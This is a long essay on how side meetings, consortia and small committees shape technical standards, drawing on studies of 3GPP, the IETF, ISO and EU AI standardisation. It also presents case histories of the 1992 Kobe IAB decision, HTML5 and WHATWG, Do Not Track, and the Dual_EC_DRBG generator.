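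Suppose two phone makers have the same number of employees and patents, but one has 40 engineers working on standards and the other has four. The first company can send people to ten outside groups. It can also test its proposals more thoroughly, answer criticism faster and attend every 3GPP meeting. It will probably have more influence in 3GPP even if nobody discusses 3GPP at the outside groups. A researcher who can't see how many engineers each company assigned to standards would wrongly attribute that influence to the company's membership in those groups.

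The main problem with the 2005 study is that Leiponen controlled for overall size and patents, but not for the number of people a company assigned to standards work. She measured memberships before influence, which helps a little, but a company that was active in 2000 was probably still active in 2001. She says the data can't show cause. The sample leans toward large, successful companies, because information on small private ones had often disappeared.

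Leiponen's measure of success with change requests makes the problem worse. About two thirds of the companies submitted no requests of their own, and the calculation seems to give them a success rate of zero, the same as companies whose requests all failed. The apparent benefit of outside memberships could therefore come partly from active companies being more likely to submit any requests. She got similar results when she counted approved requests instead, but that count depends even more on how many requests a company makes.

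Later versions of the research followed companies over several years, so each company could be compared with itself. This removes the influence of differences that never change, such as a long tradition of engineering. *Competing through cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006) found that taking part in outside consortia significantly increased a company's contributions to new specifications. Once a company had become central in the committees, it could gain further influence through change requests. Private alliances with other members also seemed to help with change requests, although they made no difference in the 2005 study. The effect of consortia is still hard to isolate fully, because a company that doubles its standards budget may join more consortia and write more proposals in the same year.

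Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, used a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian companies as outside events that changed companies' contacts. When two consortia merge, a company suddenly shares a group with others it never chose to join. If its influence then rises, the cause is less likely to be a sudden increase in its own enthusiasm for standards. This is the strongest of the designs, but it is weaker than assigning companies to consortia at random, because the most influential members may have arranged the merger. According to Simcoe's summary, the article shows that a company's position in an alliance network is correlated with the success of its proposals.

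A company's influence can also lead to contacts. Bar and Leiponen (2014) argue that companies contribute to 3GPP partly to improve their position in the network of cooperating companies. A company that contributes a good specification becomes a more attractive partner, so its contacts partly result from its earlier work.

Better data could separate some of these explanations. *Unpacking 3GPP standards* (Baron and Gupta, 2018) describes a database of 3GPP membership, meeting attendance, chairs, contributions and votes. Attendance is a more direct sign of effort than company size, so a researcher could compare companies that sent similar numbers of people to 3GPP but had different contacts elsewhere.

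Even so, counting contributions can be misleading. According to Nokia, the number of change requests that 3GPP approved each year almost doubled between 2015 and 2021. Nokia complains that analysts' rankings encourage companies to submit as much as possible. It would naturally prefer to be judged on quality, but the complaint is plausible. A company that splits one change into five requests would look five times as successful. Counts would also leave out a company's success in talking its rivals out of a damaging clause before anyone writes it down.

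Outside contact predicts influence in 3GPP. Some of this relationship is probably causal, because it also appears in studies that follow companies over time, but how much is unclear.

### Does outside contact save time?

Leiponen gives a good reason to think so. Companies can settle the main trade-offs in a small group whose members want similar things, and then bring 3GPP a more polished proposal that already has support. But none of her measures of influence involves time, so the 2005 study doesn't test this.

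She also describes a limit on how much time companies can save this way. Phone network operators and small suppliers objected to narrow groups because they couldn't afford to join dozens of them. The large equipment makers needed these companies as customers and supporters, so they eventually had to open the groups, which slowed the work again. Before the others joined, though, the founders could still set the agenda and write rules that protected their own position.

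The closest thing to a test comes from the IETF. Simcoe reasoned that a dispute should end sooner when participants have something to trade, such as support in another working group or a patent licence. A university researcher who works on one or two standards has little to offer. As he expected, having an author from a university or nonprofit organisation widened the gap between standards and comparison documents by 156 days.

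This fits the idea that private deals save time, but it is weak evidence for it. About half of the 156 days arises because these authors' comparison documents came out faster. When Simcoe compared documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 92 days and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. He also expected commercial conflict to cause longer delays when the authors had less to trade, which was true for authors from nonprofit organisations but not for those from universities. Academics may also differ from company engineers in other ways, such as having less time to revise drafts.

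All these timings also leave out any work done before the first recorded draft. Suppose a consortium spends 14 months agreeing on a text, and a standards body then approves it in 10. The official record would show 10 months, compared with 24 for a draft that spent the same two years entirely in the open committee. The early agreement would have saved no time, and companies outside the consortium would have missed the first 14 months of discussion.

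## What observers and participants report from inside standards groups

Some researchers have joined standards committees to watch how members persuade each other. *Who influences standardisation processes* (Ingvarson, 2025) draws on almost a hundred meetings and other activities, totalling about three hundred hours, between September 2020 and December 2023. Ingvarson worked as an ordinary expert in ISO, CEN and two Swedish standards bodies, mostly on risk management and public safety. He told the other members that he was also studying them, wrote notes after every session and later sorted them by theme.

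Ingvarson also counted every spoken or typed contribution, apart from greetings, in an ISO task group that was considering whether to revise ISO 31000, a risk management standard. Of the 49 members who came to at least two meetings, the five most active made 46% of the 1,784 contributions and the ten most active made 72%. The median member made 13 in almost three years, and eight members made none. Ingvarson left out the convenor, whose role he considers perhaps the most influential.

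The 12 members who weren't fluent in English spoke less than half as often per meeting as the others. But Ingvarson judged fluency himself from what people said in meetings, and someone who rarely speaks can easily seem less fluent than they are. Men spoke slightly more often than women, but the difference could have been chance.

### Rules, drafts and attendance

The chairs Ingvarson watched decided what their groups discussed and when the discussion stopped. Some opened a topic by announcing their own position, although a chair should be impartial. Others called on silent members one by one. This made people visibly uncomfortable and often produced nothing useful, but members of those groups spoke up more often. The standards bodies didn't assess chairs after appointing them. Stricter checks might put candidates off, and two groups already couldn't replace a chair who had resigned.

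Members who knew the procedures had an advantage over those who didn't. Some ended discussions by claiming that another committee had already dealt with the topic, even when this wasn't entirely true. A newcomer can't easily contradict such a claim, because checking it requires knowing what the other committees are doing.

Groups were also short of volunteers, and sometimes gave drafting work to whoever was available, including people who wrote badly. Most offers of help were welcome, but a member with an agenda can also volunteer, and everyone else then comments on that member's wording. *The Art of Multi-Party Negotiation in Standards*, a chapter of practical advice for participants, recommends preparing a first draft and lining up supporters for it before the working group exists, because the first draft shapes the structure and vocabulary of the final text. The chapter also describes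 how an editor's choice of words can steer a standard towards one technical approach without the group deciding on it.

Members also paid more attention to an opinion when the person who held it was there to argue for it. Ingvarson saw sound proposals get a good reception and later fail because nobody was present to defend them.

Ingvarson concedes that a member who speaks often doesn't necessarily change the standard. He also thinks people in risk management have less reason to hide their motives than people standardising products with a lot of money at stake, so AI committees may see rougher tactics. Because of the pandemic, all his meetings took place online, so he could watch people interrupt each other, but there were no conversations in corridors or at dinners to observe.

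### Corridors and bars at the IETF

Cath-Speth (2021) had better access to those settings. For *Changing Minds and Machines*, she spent three years as an anthropologist among IETF participants and did 65 interviews. She focused on a group of human rights advocates who wanted engineers to consider how internet protocols affect people's rights.

When she asked engineers what they did all day at IETF meetings, they told her they wrote code. When she followed them around, she found that they spent much of their time in "corridor conversations" and over drinks. These contacts are useful. One interviewee described engineers from Comcast and Verizon, two competing American internet providers, who got to know each other over beer. When one company's network was in serious trouble, its engineer could call the other for help, even though his boss would have fired him for it.

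Not everyone found it easy to join in. Some gatherings were by invitation. At one, for people working on a new version of the Internet Protocol, each guest brought a bottle of scotch. A woman who worked on human rights felt out of place, perhaps unsafe, among hundreds of men drinking. An advocate from South-East Asia spent a week collecting documents for each visa.

IETF participants formally speak for themselves, regardless of who pays for them to attend, but Cath-Speth found that engineers from companies that carry a lot of internet traffic or make popular browsers often settled technical arguments. Some of this is reasonable, because an engineer at Google who has run a protocol on the company's video traffic knows things that others don't. The advocates didn't run a network and had no such experience to cite, so they depended more on personal contacts, which were also harder for them to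 make.

They were also unused to the IETF's blunt manner. When several of them warned that a document on checking who registers website names could help governments censor people, one engineer urged the working group to ignore their text as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction" and refused to discuss it further. A senior engineer defended making entry hard, arguing that the IETF can't explain to the entire planet why each bad idea is bad. Any open group with limited time needs some kind of filter, but this one selects for people who are persistent and can tolerate harsh criticism, traits that are only loosely related to being right.

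Cath-Speth describes one case in which the participants' outlook may have affected the standards. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance in 2013, engineers worked on encrypting the lookups that turn a website's name into a numeric address, because these reveal which sites a person visits. The proposed solutions hid the lookups from governments, but some companies could still see them. A senior engineer told her that the companies' business model was out of scope.

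The advocates did get a hearing, however. In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, written under the name Cath, she describes how they started a research group in 2014, drew up to 120 people to its sessions and published guidance for engineers in 2017. One of the group's chairs also addressed a plenary meeting. Yet they had limited success in getting engineers to use the guidance. Cath attributes this to a belief that engineers shouldn't prescribe how others use their technology. So a good many engineers heard the argument and weren't persuaded. Cath co-wrote the guidance, which gave her a close view of the debate and presumably some stake in how engineers received it.

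### The IETF's case for informality

Two engineers, Eggert and Camarillo (2012), had earlier defended small private gatherings at the IETF in *Considerations for Having a Successful "Bar BOF" Side Meeting*. (BOF stands for "birds of a feather", the IETF's name for a session on possible new work.) They complained that informal get-togethers had turned into imitations of official sessions, with slides, microphone queues and "a distinct lack of drinks". They recommended inviting only the people a discussion needs and usually not announcing the meeting publicly. A few people around a restaurant table can take a half-formed idea apart and improve it, while a larger audience brings spectators who need the basics explained and others who want their own topic added.

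Eggert and Camarillo stress that a side meeting can't decide anything for a working group, which can reach consensus only in official sessions or on its mailing list. This rule protects the formal decision, but participants probably still don't decide independently if the preferences they arrive with tend to prevail, as in Stasser and Titus's experiment. A participant with more than ten years of experience in standards meetings, writing on slhck.info, reports often hearing that "everyone" agreed on a point when only a small group had.

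The IETF has since moved away from selective invitations. According to its *side meetings* page, organisers should let any registered participant attend free of charge. For its Dublin meeting, the IETF also barred working-group business from side meetings. Its open-door rule there covered side meetings on a public list, so it presumably didn't apply to private gatherings such as dinners among friends.

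How a chair handles objections afterwards may matter more. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that rough consensus depends on whether the group has properly considered each technical objection, however few people hold it. If 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until someone deals with the congestion. But if a company gets 100 employees to email their support for an idea the group has already rejected for good reasons, and they add nothing new, the chair can go ahead without them. A company therefore gains little by lining up supporters in private, provided the chair follows this principle.

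Resnick also warns chairs not to mistake exhaustion for agreement. An objection still needs an answer even if the person who raised it has given up. He condemns horse-trading, in which two members drop their objections to each other's proposals and the flaws they objected to end up in the standard.

*The Art of Multi-Party Negotiation in Standards* gives almost the opposite advice. Participants should look for trades, support others on matters they don't care about themselves, and expect the favour to be returned months later, perhaps in another committee. If they have prepared well, the formal meeting only confirms what they have already arranged. Simcoe expected disputes to end sooner when participants had something to exchange, and these trades might be how that happens. Resnick objects that the time saved comes from leaving problems unsolved.

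He admits that many IETF practices fall short of his principles. Some chairs treat humming as a vote, and asking first who supports a proposal can produce more support for it. By his standard, the engineer's reply to the human rights advocates was inadequate because it didn't answer their point about censorship. But someone who disagrees with the chair about whether an objection has been answered has to appeal, and a newcomer is less likely to know how or to want to.

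### Consumers and trade unions in European standards

Cath (2026) argues in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally* that the IETF's culture has implications for the EU, which increasingly relies on standards bodies to achieve the aims of its laws. Europe's formal committees work differently from the IETF, but people from outside industry have described some of the same difficulties there.

Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, recorded these difficulties in the early days of JTC 21. For the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, she interviewed seven people, most of them JTC 21 participants, in spring 2022, before the Commission had finalised its request for AI standards. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who worked there on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, estimated that each standard took two to ten hours of work a month. A standard takes two to five years,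 and a committee works on several at once. He also found that people had to attend the less important early stages, or the others would disregard them at the important ones.

Taking part could have little effect on a standard's text. After Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard, his confederation's suggestions appeared in a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, recalled six years of work that changed one line. But David Filip, who works on standards at Huawei, told Galvagna that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a final text, so a one-line change may not be unusually small.

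Giovannini's other examples are more worrying because they involve evidence of harm. ANEC collected evidence from experts in burns hospitals that existing norms for the surface temperature of household appliances were unsafe. Industry representatives kept to the norms anyway, and she believes they did so because safer materials would have cost more. In another case, a group drawn mainly from Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers chose a colour contrast for lift buttons that was too low for visually impaired people. The Commission refused to cite that standard, but only after the group had finished its work. These accounts come from one side, and Galvagna found no sign that JTC 21 had the same problem at the time.

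Counting lines also misses what outsiders contribute at the start. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with helping to shape a working group's agenda. In a group on algorithmic bias at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also publishes standards, people without a computing background came up with annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries. The chair thought the group would have left these out without them.

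In 2022, Galvagna's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21. Smith later counted 17. The two figures may not cover the same categories, but more outside groups seem to have joined.

ISO has tried to balance the membership more directly. For ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, it sorted experts into six groups: industry, labour, consumers, government, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group that included researchers. Each country could send one expert from each group. This makes the industry majority that Giovannini describes much harder to form. But equal seats don't give a trade unionist ten spare hours a month, and experienced members can still volunteer to write the text. ISO 26000 is also only guidance, not intended for certification. Companies would have more reason to fight over seats on a committee whose standards carry legal effects.

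### Small firms, powerful firms and people who stay away

Long service is an advantage in all of these settings because veterans know the procedures, have favours to call in and can become chairs or editors. There is less agreement about small companies. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) describes large multinationals as supplying most of the people in standards work, while small firms, academics and NGOs struggle to keep up. It bases this on earlier literature, not on a count of JTC 21's members. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), citing a study by Kilian and colleagues, describes JTC 21's membership as largely from industry, but that could include firms of any size.

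Ingvarson found that small private companies, often consultancies, were over-represented in some of his groups. A consultant can probably earn money from knowing a risk-management standard well, but a small AI developer gets no such income from attending and loses an engineer for the day. The presence of small firms is therefore weak evidence that small AI developers have a say.

*The Art of Multi-Party Negotiation in Standards* describes better prospects for start-ups. In most consortia each company has one vote, and a small company that sends the same well-informed person to every meeting can do better than a large one whose representatives keep changing. This is a practitioner's impression, and the start-up still has to pay for that person's time.

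Accounts also differ on how far open procedures restrain the largest firms. Nottingham (2026), in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, argues that these firms are constrained because competitors, technical experts and civil society examine what they propose. Cath-Speth found that engineers from these firms often decided arguments. Both could be right. Google's rivals have good reason to look for faults in its proposals, but much less reason to spend time on a human rights advocate's proposal, which needs engineers willing to build it.

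Some people drop out before an observer can learn anything about them. Besides the 49 members Ingvarson counted, 17 people signed up for the ISO task group but never came, and he suggests asking them why. Galvagna questioned organisations that had relevant expertise but took no part in JTC 21. Fewer than a quarter had members in enough countries to qualify for liaison status. Most of the organisations were certain that they couldn't spare the time, and one was unsure.

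## Case histories from internet standards

Ingvarson and Cath-Speth watched people persuade each other, but they could rarely trace a decision from a private conversation to its effects years later. Four disputes over internet standards can be traced this way because participants left public emails, drafts and, in one case, a frank account of their own mistakes. Three of the disputes became famous because people fought in public, and the fourth because of a leak. They can therefore show how informal agreement goes wrong and what corrects it, but not how often this happens.

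### Kobe, 1992: a board that chose too early

By 1991, engineers feared that the internet would run out of addresses. The Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data between networks, used 32-bit addresses, so there could be only about 4.3 billion of them. A group called ROAD recommended a short-term repair but couldn't settle on a long-term one. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which manages the IETF's working groups, then proposed six more months of analysis. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) ranked above the IESG and made the final decisions on standards at the time.

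The IAB met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992 and rejected the delay. On 1 July its chair, Lyman Chapin (1992), announced in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group* that the board wanted the IETF to base the next version of IP on CLNP, an existing protocol with 160-bit addresses. CLNP belonged to OSI, ISO's rival family of network standards. The board named no alternative so that everyone would work towards one goal. Chapin argued that the IETF's usual method, in which many proposals compete until one emerges, was too slow for an internet that might "drown in its own explosive success". He admitted that the step offended internet traditions.

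Silence almost counted as support when Daniel Karrenberg forwarded the announcement to RIPE, a forum of European network operators, and suggested endorsing it. After a single reply, which was favourable, he asked whether he could conclude that all of RIPE agreed. He then wondered how many readers had assumed that silence would count as agreement, and asked those in favour to write to him individually.

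Craig Partridge (1992) objected the next day on the IETF's own mailing list, in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*. He argued that any later change to the internet's central protocol would need ISO's approval, and that ISO had very different ideas about matters such as testing a standard before adopting it. He also pointed out that CLNP didn't support multicasting, which sends one stream of data to many recipients. IP multicasting already worked and was available in commercial products, so he estimated that CLNP was about five years behind. He asked the IAB to develop at least one other approach in parallel. The thread grew to more than 40 messages, nine of them from Chapin.

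The board's choice lasted less than a month. A record 687 people attended the IETF meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 13 July. According to the IETF's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Fourth Internet Engineering Task Force* (1992), they heard two new proposals for handling the internet's growth, and the IETF kept all the candidates under consideration until November, as the IESG had recommended. Supporters of one proposal, IPAE, had already tried it out in a widely used operating system, which took them less than a week and about 400 lines of new code.

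In a talk at the same meeting, David Clark, a former chair of the IAB, rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code", which became the IETF's motto. The historian Andrew Russell, in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), treats the phrase as a summary of the engineers' political and technical values. Russell (2004), in *Re*, a message to an internet history mailing list, also remarks that people remember the slogan because it is catchy and forget how much of the talk concerned security and tensions over procedure. Among the things Clark said the community did badly was adapting its processes to its size. He also thought the IESG might need some checks on its power.

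It is still debatable whether the IAB had decided anything. Steve Crocker (1994) reports in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* that many of its members thought they were giving advice and opening the discussion. Chapin's message supports both readings, since he wrote of recommendations and invited debate but also insisted that detailed engineering must begin at once. Crocker partly blames growth. The IAB had once been in close contact with the technical groups, but by 1992 two or three layers of management separated them. On this account, the board's mistake was failing to consult informally with the people who would have to build the new protocol.

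The board may also have ruined the chances of CLNP, the protocol it favoured. In *OSI*, another mailing-list discussion, Dave Crocker recalls Kobe as a "preemptive termination" of a consensus effort that was making progress. He also remembers CLNP holding up well on technical merit until then, which is more telling because he was hardly neutral. He had presented IPAE at Cambridge and served on the IESG, whose advice the board had rejected. Others in the discussion thought that the community had overreacted and that the later ground rules favoured anything but CLNP.

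In August, Vint Cerf, the president of the Internet Society, asked for a working group on how the community made decisions, and Steve Crocker became its chair. He and Carl Malamud proposed replacing both boards. At the next IETF meeting, in November, participants worked on the problem over meals and in hallways as well as in scheduled sessions. The most active probably held a dozen or more meetings in three days. On the Tuesday, Chapin and other IAB members conceded the main point, that the IESG would make all decisions on standards, including the final one. This brought decisions a step closer to the working groups. The participants also agreed that a committee of seven volunteers would handle appointments to both boards, with members drawn by lot if more than seven came forward. Anyone who had attended two IETF meetings could volunteer.

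The reform that followed Kobe also came out of private conversations, but this time people with opposing views took part and then presented the result to an open session, which could have rejected it. Settling who had the authority to refuse further analysis took about six months, roughly as long as the IAB had been asked to wait for that analysis. The Internet Society's trustees gave their general approval in December, and the first members had been chosen by the new method by the time of the spring 1993 meeting (IETF, 1993).

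Engineers who came regularly and wrote code gained most from this. ISO's supporters lost, and Russell doubts that openness won. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Dave Crocker, 2026) quotes an exchange in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's 2014 book. According to Sullivan, the book argues that OSI's old-fashioned committees were in one important sense more open, since the early internet's designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department.

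The new arrangement had its own delays. *The Great Debate*, a mailing-list discussion, reproduces a complaint from February 1995 by Fred Baker, a working group chair. He said companies were telling him that the IETF took so long that they felt forced to use proprietary methods, and he considered the IESG a major cause. A month later another participant filed a formal appeal over the IESG's "paralysis and inactivity". The IETF published its first specification of IPv6, the successor protocol, at the end of 1995 and did not base it on CLNP. The central pool of IPv4 addresses lasted until 2011, partly because of the short-term repair that the IAB had also backed, so although the emergency was real, there was more time for consultation than the board had believed.

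### HTML5: a text from the browser makers

HTML is the language of web pages, and the DOM is the model through which programs read and change a page. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the formal body in this dispute, wrote the standards for both. The browser makers Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up the outside group, WHATWG, in 2004. *Browser Vendors Win War With W3C* (2019) quotes the journalist Catalin Cimpanu, who attributes the move to the W3C's slowness and its wish to steer HTML towards a variant called XHTML.

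WHATWG worked on what became HTML5 while the W3C worked on XHTML 2.0. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), WHATWG gained speed early, and XHTML 2.0 was still incomplete when the W3C asked WHATWG for help in October 2006. In 2007 a new W3C group took WHATWG's draft as its starting text. By then the browser makers had decided the document's structure and most of its approach, and everyone else was commenting on it. The W3C closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009.

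The W3C and WHATWG divided the editing of HTML in 2012 and their versions later diverged, leaving web developers with two competing versions of the standard. The conflict peaked in April 2018, when the W3C wanted to approve version 4.1 of the DOM. According to Cimpanu's *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, all four of WHATWG's members at the time, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, opposed it. The W3C had hundreds of other members, but the standard did not advance and the browsers never implemented it.

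In May 2019, the W3C announced that it would stop competing with WHATWG over HTML and the DOM. WHATWG would maintain both as "living standards", which editors change continually, and the W3C would turn snapshots of them into its own recommendations. The memorandum from W3C (2019) describes WHATWG's purpose as creating standards that browsers can implement. An update from W3C (2021) extended the arrangement to more specifications. The W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's text as the replacement for all earlier versions of HTML.

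It is hard to say how much time this saved. The W3C didn't publish HTML5 as a recommendation until 2014, ten years after WHATWG began, and an official timetable starting in 2007 would omit the first three of those years. But browsers had been adding parts of HTML5 long before 2014, and users could benefit from each part right away. XHTML 2.0 took years of committee work and never reached users. By that comparison the private group was faster, mainly because it worked on something its members intended to build.

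The people who lost influence were those who care about the web but don't make a browser, such as publishers, makers of screen readers for blind people, and small software firms. They had a formal role at the W3C, where an objection could hold up approval. Under the 2019 agreement, a W3C working group helps them raise issues and propose solutions, but WHATWG controls the text. A screen-reader company can still get a change made by persuading a browser's engineers, but it can't outvote them.

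That loss was probably smaller than it looks, because the W3C's approval had already become a formality for the browser makers. If hundreds of members had passed DOM 4.1 over the four companies' opposition, no browser would have followed it. The agreement also required changes from WHATWG. According to the W3C, talks began in December 2017, after WHATWG had adopted working procedures and a patent policy similar to the W3C's. Over 15 years the informal group had taken on some of the duties of a formal one, but it was still not obliged to share control.

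### Do Not Track: a text that few would follow

The W3C's work on Do Not Track had the opposite problem. A wide range of people wrote the standard, but the companies that would have to obey it were free to walk away. Under the proposal, a browser would tell each website whether its user agreed to tracking. Sending that signal is easy, but it was hard to agree on what counts as tracking and what a website must do when it receives the signal.

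The Tracking Protection Working Group started in 2011. Someone from Intel chaired it, and its compliance document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), lists editors from Google and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. By May 2013 the group had reached its eighth face-to-face meeting, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, started a companion group for people who couldn't keep up with that pace. It was meant to give consumer and privacy organisations a meaningful part even if they never joined a call or attended a meeting, according to W3C's *Do-Not-Track Community Group*.

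If any smaller group settled the main questions in private, its agreement didn't hold. The W3C's rules made this a bigger problem than it would have been at the IETF. Nottingham points out that the W3C defines consensus as substantial support with no sustained objection from anyone, so in theory one person can block it. The chair may record the dissent and move on, but Nottingham thinks this definition encourages groups to avoid dissent and can leave them stuck.

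The group did finish its texts. The compliance document became a candidate for adoption in April 2016, after which the W3C required evidence of use. The final charter, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016), gave the group two more years and a tenth of one staff member's time. The participants hoped to show that websites could use the signal to manage the consent that EU privacy law requires, but websites mostly didn't use it that way. On 17 January 2019, Jia (2019) announced for the W3C that the group was closing because "adoption has not proceeded". The specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, remains available as a Note, a document without the status of a standard.

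The group also had to negotiate its explanation of the failure. The chair circulated a draft that blamed it on too few W3C members being willing to implement the standard. Wendy Seltzer of the W3C replied that it was websites that were in short supply. Her correction matters because a working group can count how many of its members support a standard, but it can't commit the thousands of sites and advertising companies outside it. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, a participant's account, blames browser companies for hardly trying to build the part that handles consent, and the advertising industry for refusing to respect the signal.

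Unlike the rivals in Farrell and Simcoe's model, companies that earned money from tracking did best if the talks never ended. For more than seven years, they could take part in good standing while tracking users as before. Users who turned on the signal believing it protected them may have been worse off than if it had never existed.

Fewer participants would not necessarily have produced a better result. Five advertising companies and a browser maker might have agreed on a text within a year, but it would probably have restricted little. Do Not Track gave companies no reason to comply. Global Privacy Control, a later signal that works in much the same way, has fared better in California, where state privacy rules require businesses to honour it.

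### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness that experts had pointed out

The most serious of the four cases began in a little-known committee and concerned Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator for making the secret keys that encryption depends on. Such a generator turns a short random seed into a long string of random-looking bits, and anyone who can predict the string can read the encrypted messages. Dual_EC_DRBG came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises the government on protecting its communications and also intercepts the communications of others.

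The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the bits of the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q and takes its next secret from the horizontal coordinate of *s*P. If whoever picked the points chose a number *e*, set P equal to *e*Q, and kept *e*, they can reconstruct *s*Q from the output and multiply it by *e*. Since *e* × *s*Q = *s* × *e*Q = *s*P, this reveals the next secret and every output after it.

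The generator leaves a few bits of each coordinate out of its output, and the attacker has to guess them. The version for a common 256-bit curve drops 16 bits, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities for a computer to try. Each further bit dropped would double the work.

Work on the standard, X9.82, started in 1998 in a US committee for the financial industry. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (John Kelsey, 2015) describes little progress until about 2003, when the NSA's generator went into the draft. Kelsey works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that has since also drafted guidance on AI. NIST and NSA staff wrote the financial standard together, and from 2005 the same authors prepared a parallel NIST document, SP 800-90. Readers of the NIST version couldn't easily tell that NSA staff had helped write it, because it mentioned them only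 in the acknowledgements.

Outsiders found both of the generator's main flaws early enough to fix them. In 2005 researchers noticed that whoever chose the points P and Q could have a secret way in, or trapdoor. The drafters added a method for generating other points safely, but they still recommended the NSA's points, and NIST's validation programme required products to include them. Kelsey thinks nobody ever used the safe method. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was slightly biased. Dropping more bits would have removed the bias and, as people realised later, made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said this wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted its word and published the standard that year.

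When the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG in a 2007 magazine column, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the generator. In September 2013, news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden described an NSA programme for putting weaknesses into commercial encryption and influencing standards. Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the generator. In 2014, NIST started removing it from SP 800-90, about eight years after the standard was published.

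Over 50 validated products contained the generator by then, and some versions of a popular encryption library used it by default. The panel that reviewed the affair for NIST (2014) had seven outside members. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA instead of exercising its own judgement. At the time, NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on its staff.

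Kelsey's explanation is mostly about how small committees work. The people editing the standard formed a closed circle that ignored or played down outside comments, and one member championed Dual_EC_DRBG. Felten adds that a committee looking for compromise will often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that "seems harmless" to the rest. The other members accepted Dual_EC_DRBG because they could choose different generators from the same standard and had little reason to oppose this one. NIST's staff told the panel that they had asked themselves whether they thought it had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one.

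The NSA's private advice had sometimes been helpful. In the 1970s, the agency helped to revise DES, a US encryption standard, and recommended changes to its internal tables without explaining them. People suspected sabotage, but years later public researchers discovered a method of attack and found that the changes protected against it. The NSA had also argued for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break and for which Felten could find no technical justification. When the standard was being set, outsiders couldn't tell which advice was good and which was bad.

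The panel had limits too. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before release, and some relevant documents were not available when Felten wrote his report. Federal law also prevented the members from writing a joint report, so each wrote their own, which at least left their differences visible. Cerf, who also served on the panel, considered NIST's staff "probably overly hard on themselves". He and the others wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be free to reject the NSA's advice, though the law still requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA.

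NIST promised to list every co-author, publish the comments it receives and answer each one publicly, and keep a proper record of drafts and meetings. Its staff had struggled to reconstruct what happened because each author had kept files differently. NIST (2015) later reported changes to its procedures, investments and relations with outsiders. Informal comments were harder to handle, and in early 2015 NIST was still working out how to record them. Useful warnings often come in conversation or from people who can't speak publicly.

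Kelsey doubted that any of this would be enough to prevent another such case. He put more trust in independent expertise, a changed culture at NIST, and staff who expect attacks on the standards process from inside. He seems right about the paperwork. If a rule had required the cover to list every co-author, readers would have known that the NSA was involved, but NIST already knew that.

### When working code restrains the powerful

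The slogan from 1992 implies that working implementations act as a check on committees, and at Cambridge they did. Partridge could point to multicasting that people were already using, and anyone who thought CLNP was a mistake could build an alternative and demonstrate it. Many companies and universities ran the internet's equipment, so no single one could declare its own code the winner. By the spring of 1993, supporters of competing proposals to replace IP were giving demonstrations in the IETF's terminal room.

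Running code had a different effect on HTML. It showed that browser makers didn't want to implement XHTML 2.0, but after that only their code counted, because hardly anyone else can get a large share of the public to use a new browser. When four companies supply nearly all the implementations, requiring working code in effect gives them a veto. With Do Not Track, websites and advertisers held the veto. Engineers could show that the signal worked, but this put no pressure on companies that understood it and preferred to ignore it.

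Existing implementations made the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG harder to correct. The Defense Department was already using the generator, and some companies had started building the financial committee's version, so each correction would have made somebody's product non-compliant. Ordinary testing could not have uncovered the trapdoor either, since a generator with a trapdoor runs exactly like one without. Working implementations are therefore weak evidence that a standard is safe, even though they are good evidence that it can be built.

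Taking more time didn't help either. The financial committee spent nine years on X9.82, compared with the IAB's two days in Kobe, and approved the final version in 2007, two years after learning about the trapdoor. The IAB's critics succeeded within weeks because the board needed them to build what it had chosen. The cryptographers who warned about Dual_EC_DRBG were right on both points, but the drafters didn't need their help and had no duty to give them the kind of reasoned answer that Resnick later described for the IETF.

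## Court records and archives on product and workplace safety standards

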